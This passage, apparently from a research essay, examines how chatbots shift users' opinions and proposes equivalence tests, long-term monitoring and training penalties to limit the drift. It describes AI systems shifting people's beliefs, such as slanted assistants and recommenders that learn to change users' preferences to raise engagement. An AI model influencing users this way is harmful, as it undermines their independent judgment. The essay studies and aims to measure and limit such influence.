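$|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. If all the concepts are unrelated, $D$ is 1, and if they are identical, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts where $|T|/|T_{uv}|$ averages 1,000, $D$ is 0.5.

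For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend also turned downward at each of three dates when WildChat switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues argue that most other influences change gradually and shouldn't cause a sudden turn on those dates. But because a new version may attract different users or be better at different tasks, they repeated the analysis within the most active 1% of users. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and their preferred measure was not ($p = .07$). They call the evidence early-stage and ask for randomised trials.

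Even a firm result would show only what people typed about, not what they believed. A user who asks ten questions about abortion law, instead of one on each of ten moral issues, lowers the diversity score without changing her mind about anything. The score also measures how similar messages are to each other, not whether users converge toward the model.

### Why simulated users don't count

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. The copies' opinions ended up near one extreme on all four topics. The simulations show how a feedback loop could work, but the copies were told how much to trust the authority, whereas people decide this for themselves. People also talk to friends, read the news and forget some of what they hear.

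*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark built on invented users, not a long-term study of real ones. It contains 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Annotators wrote 40% of the series and a language model generated the rest. A preset schedule determines when each user changes her mind, and the benchmark tests how accurately seven models can infer her current belief from the transcripts.

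The tested models cannot influence these users, because the users' beliefs are scripted in advance. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models are measurably reinforcing users' identities. Showing that would require real users who might have changed differently with another model. The score meant to show whether a model resists drift when the user's belief stays the same is also flawed. It compares the direction of the model's revised estimate with the direction of the true change. If the true change is exactly zero, every model gets a perfect score, so any other score depends on small changes in the annotators' ratings.

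The benchmark usefully distinguishes people who revise a belief because of new evidence from those who change it because of a model's repeated nudging. This distinction is hard to apply to real conversations. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Researchers would therefore have to check the claims in each transcript before concluding that a participant had learned something.

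## Setting and enforcing a limit on drift

A study that finds no significant drift hasn't shown that drift is small. In the debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people moved 0.12 points further toward the chatbot's side on a five-point scale than a control group did, a difference that was not significant. The 95% confidence interval around 0.12 therefore includes zero. Since such an interval normally extends equally far in both directions, it must also include 0.24. Researchers often treat a result like this as evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly all because a result was not significant.

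### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest drift that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out a drift that large. If $\hat d$ is the estimated drift and SE is its standard error, they calculate

$$t_L = \frac{\hat d + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat d - \Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

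In a large sample, they can conclude at the 5% level that the drift is between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ if $t_L$ is above 1.645 and $t_U$ is below −1.645. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 0.10 points on a five-point scale, a study could come out in any of these ways:

| Estimated drift | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
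|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | No detectable drift, and any drift is within the limit |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.073 | Real drift, within the limit |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.12 | Nothing settled |
| 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.044 to 0.176 | Real drift, possibly above the limit |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.117 to 0.183 | Real drift, above the limit |

Researchers who only want an upper limit on movement toward the model can skip $t_L$ and test $t_U$ alone.

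Small margins require large studies. For two equal groups and a true drift of zero, Lakens gives the number of people needed in each group as

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is in standard deviations and the $z$ values depend on the error rates the researchers accept. If people's changes have a standard deviation of one point, a margin of 0.10 requires 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. Testing only the upper limit reduces this to about 1,240, but if the true drift is 0.04, it takes about 3,400. With the 380 people per group that Akbulut and colleagues planned for, the 90% interval would extend 0.12 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would leave the question open.

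Statistics alone can't justify a margin of 0.10. It is the average change if one person in ten moves a full step, say from "neutral" to "agree", and nobody else moves. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. That is reasonable for a first study of a question, but it makes a poor safety limit because smaller studies get wider margins. With 100 people per group, the margin would be 0.41 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is one point, that is nearly as large as the shift caused by the deliberately slanted assistant in the experiment on standardised testing.

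A limit on the average can also miss large changes in a few people. If 5% of users move a full point and the rest don't, the average drift is only 0.05 points. Researchers can compare the share of users who move by a point or more with the share in the comparison group, and set a separate limit on the difference. Requiring every topic to pass is stricter still. Even when there is no drift, if each of 20 topics has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time.

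### Why a single session can't bound long use

Suppose that each session moves a user by $s$ toward the model and that a share $r$ of the accumulated change survives until the next session. The total just after session $n$ is

$$T_n = s + r\,T_{n-1} = \frac{s\,(1 - r^n)}{1 - r}$$

which approaches $s/(1-r)$ as the sessions continue. With $s = 0.05$, the totals are:

| Share surviving | After 1 session | After 5 | After 50 | Eventually |
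|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $r = 0.98$ | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.59 | 2.5 |

The two users look identical after one session and would be hard to tell apart in a five-day trial, but the second eventually changes ten times as much as the first. To keep the eventual total below 0.10, each session would have to add less than 0.02 for the first user and less than 0.002 for the second. By Lakens's formula, showing that a session adds less than 0.002 would require more than four million people per group.

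These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured $r$ for ordinary chatbot use, and it probably isn't constant, since the effects of persuasion seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. The value of $s$ would change too, because a user who starts one point from the model's position can't converge by 2.5 points. The formula shows only that a small effect per session is compatible with almost any long-run total.

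The remedy is to measure drift over the period the limit covers, for example with the 20-week panel. Suppose the estimate of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 came from such a panel. If drift continued at the same pace for a year, the estimate would be 0.104 and the 90% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.19. The same data would support a limit of 0.10 for 20 weeks but not for a year. If measurements showed that drift had levelled off by week 12, a longer extrapolation would be easier to defend. The limit also applies only to people, topics and amounts of use similar to those studied, and a new version of the model could invalidate it.

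### A monitoring routine

Models change every few months, so anyone enforcing a limit has to keep measuring drift. A developer could do this, ideally with an outside institute collecting the data. For each new version, they would save a frozen reference and record the model's position on each survey topic, while keeping the old references in use.

Every three months, the institute would ask a random sample of consenting users for unaided writing and survey answers. It would also need a comparison that doesn't require people to give up chatbots. If the developer released a new version to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else, the institute could compare the two groups. This would show whether the new version shifts users' language and beliefs more than the old one, but not how far either shifts them from where they would be without a chatbot. To measure that, the institute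 would still need a smaller panel that includes a group that doesn't use chatbots.

Each survey should also include control topics, and each writing analysis placebo words, to catch changes that have nothing to do with the model.

The alarm threshold can follow three-sided testing, described in a tutorial by Isager, which tests whether an effect is significantly below, within or above the chosen limits. An interval wholly above 0.10 would set off the alarm. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the true drift is exactly at the limit, eight quarterly checks at the 5% level have about a 34% chance of producing at least one, assuming independent samples. Dividing the 5% among the checks keeps that chance to about 5% but makes a real excess harder to detect.

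The rule must also cover inconclusive results, or a developer could avoid every alarm by surveying too few people. One solution is to give the developer a fixed period, perhaps a year, to show that drift is within the limit, and to treat failure to do so as a breach.

After an alarm, the institute would repeat the measurement on new people and identify the topics responsible. The developer would then change the model, give the changed version to a random half of users and check whether drift slows. Small pilots can catch some problems earlier. When Akbulut and colleagues piloted their relationship-advice study with 119 people for two days, they saw the model escalating the emotional content of conversations and rewrote its instructions before the main trial.

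That trial is also a useful model for consent. An ethics board reviewed it, and the researchers explained its purpose to all participants afterwards, including those who had left early. Participants could then have their survey answers and chat logs permanently deleted. A monitoring programme would also hold political opinions, and a propagandist could use a record of which answers changed which people's minds. The outside institute should therefore keep the individual records and give the developer only averages. The institute doesn't need full conversations, because it can estimate exposure from counts of how often each person discussed each topic.

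### Measures for users and interfaces

Warnings did not reduce the opinion shift in the autocomplete experiments, so researchers have looked for measures that change how people use the model, such as having them think first. Wong and colleagues had 196 university students improve a product alone, with ChatGPT however they liked, or by developing their own ideas before asking ChatGPT to improve them. All the students then invented a product without help. On this second task, those who had thought first came up with more creative solutions than either of the other groups, although they had done no better on the first task than those working alone. Students who had used ChatGPT freely were the most creative on the first task, but on the second they were no more creative than those who had worked alone.

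This suggests that people who think first keep more of their own ability, but it doesn't show that their ideas or opinions are less like the model's. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment with 269 professionals in which those who wrote a draft before using AI felt as much ownership of the text as those who had no AI. Feeling ownership is weak evidence of independence, though. Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers who felt fully in control because they could always edit or reject the assistant's suggestions and took only ideas they agreed with, but its suggestions still determined which ideas they considered.

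Another approach is to show people how much they are borrowing from the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that AI suggestions brought people's answers closer to the AI's in wording, structure and sentiment, most strongly when the AI gave a finished answer rather than an outline. The researchers then built a display that showed the similarity as people wrote, and participants used it to monitor their borrowing and decide when to paraphrase. But paraphrasing lowers the overlap in wording without removing the borrowed idea, so a test of the display should compare the arguments people later make without assistance.

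Bhat and colleagues recommend changing where and when suggestions appear. An assistant could complete sentences inline only when the writer's direction is clear, and move suggestions that might change her topic or stance to a sidebar. It could also offer several alternatives and show how each would alter the text. These recommendations are inferred from interviews and logs, and still need to be tested in an experiment. The trial by Kumar and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a second assistant.

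Balanced suggestions can still draw users toward the model's position. Suppose a model always gives both sides equal weight, so its position is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If supporters of a policy move from 80 to 70 and opponents from 20 to 30, both groups have moved 10 points toward the model. Some people would welcome this as moderation, but it is still convergence. A limit on drift covers this movement toward the middle as well as the one-sided influence that balance guards against.

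The best-tested change to a model's output is a selection method that Röttger and colleagues used to roughly halve the exaggeration in AI-written paragraphs. They trained a model on readers' ratings to predict how a new paragraph would come across, then used it to choose among several versions. Their method concerns text rather than opinions. A developer could use a similar method to select answers that are less likely to change users' opinions, but would need data on how readers' opinions change instead of their impressions of an author.

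### What developers and governments check

Developers already test their models for political bias, though not for effects on users. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic runs such evaluations before every launch, according to its *Election safeguards update*. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

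A model can do well on this test and still change people's minds. If it helps a supporter and an opponent of a policy equally well, both may end up more certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers only one answer to one short request, focuses mainly on American politics, and uses one of many possible definitions of bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring this problem. Its test of about 500 questions scores, among other things, whether a model amplifies the user's political stance and whether it covers one side more than the other. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. Someone who discusses politics every day would then get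 biased answers much more often than the overall figure suggests.

Users' opinions about whether a model is biased don't show how much it influences them, so its influence has to be measured separately. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more people trusted. But in the autocomplete experiments, most people called slanted suggestions balanced. A model that seems more neutral may also have more influence, because people trust it more.

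The US federal government has made neutrality a condition of buying language models. The White House budget office's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include terms on these principles in new contracts for the models. The Energy Department's guidance for applying the memorandum, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), names the principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

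Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies with the OMB memorandum's principles. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes this as directing vendors to measure political bias. The memorandum forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). An unintended lean could change users' opinions just as much. Since the principles concern what a model produces, a vendor could satisfy them without measuring any change in its users.

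### Penalising changes in preferences

A developer could also train a system to avoid changing its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this for recommenders, the programs that choose posts or videos for people, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement may learn to shift people's preferences toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Ordinary engagement scores don't penalise this shift, because a user with new preferences may be just as engaged.

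Carroll and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training objective:

$$E\left[u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\, \tilde u_t^\top x_t\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at time $t$, and $u_t$ represents her current preferences, so $u_t^\top x_t$ is how much she values the item now. The second term is how much she would have valued it with her original preferences, $u_0$. In the third term, $\tilde u_t$ represents the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her random items, which approximates how she would have changed anyway. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms matter.

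In simulations with equal weights, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the chosen items rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by users' original preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. The recommender did nearly as well when it trained on a model of the users learned from their past choices, which is how it would have to train in practice. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

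To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer would need a model that predicts how answers change beliefs, and anyone with such a model could use it to persuade people instead. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, since people change for good reasons too. Their comparison with random items allows for some natural change, but the same rule would reduce a chatbot's reward whenever it taught someone something she wouldn't have learned otherwise.

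### Which changes are objectionable

A limit on drift that counted useful learning as harm would reward a chatbot for teaching users nothing. Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and learns from a chatbot that it isn't. She also learns the term "regression to the mean" and starts using it when she discusses sports results. Both changes bring her closer to the model, and both are improvements.

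The proposal to object only to changes that people don't notice has two problems. People pick up most of their vocabulary without noticing, from friends as well as machines, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. The proposal also assumes that someone who knows an assistant is pushing her toward a view can protect herself by questioning its arguments or no longer using it. She can do so only if she knows about the influence, but knowing isn't enough to protect people, as the failed warnings showed.

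Another proposal is to ask whether the person changed her mind for good reasons. This accounts for the Great Wall example, since the chatbot could give her evidence that would convince a careful person. It also explains what is wrong when an opinion changes because of flattery or repetition. But good reasons can come from a biased selection. An assistant that mentions only true drawbacks of fracking gives its user sound reasons to oppose it, and one that mentions only true benefits gives sound reasons to support it. Each user responded sensibly to what she read, but the assistant's selection determined her opinion. The test is also of little help with vocabulary, because nobody needs a reason to say "cup" instead of "mug".

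Judging drift by endorsement leaves the decision to the user. Researchers would tell her how her views had changed and what part the model played, then ask whether she was content with the result. Most people would be glad to have learned a useful term, and many would object to having changed their vote because of an autocomplete tool. But she would be answering after her views had changed, so a model that had thoroughly persuaded her would probably get her approval, much as a recommender that changes its users' preferences can still score well on engagement. Asking her in advance what influence she would accept avoids this problem, but she wouldn't yet know what she might learn.

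Of these, reasons are the best basis for a limit, because researchers can test for them without relying entirely on people's accounts of themselves. On questions with a known answer, they can count only movement toward the model's errors, not movement toward the truth. On contested questions, they can give everyone the same arguments and randomly vary which side comes first. If people's opinions depend on the order, the arguments alone can't explain the difference. To check whether the model selected arguments in a biased way, researchers can show people the strongest ones it left out and see whether they change their minds again. Endorsement is most informative after people have seen both sides.

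None of these tests applies to a population. If a million people learn from the same model to argue against the death penalty on grounds of cost, each may have a good reason and endorse the change. But fewer people may then mention the risk of executing someone innocent, which would make public debate worse. Homogenisation therefore needs a separate limit from drift, with its own margin for how much more alike people's unaided arguments may become.
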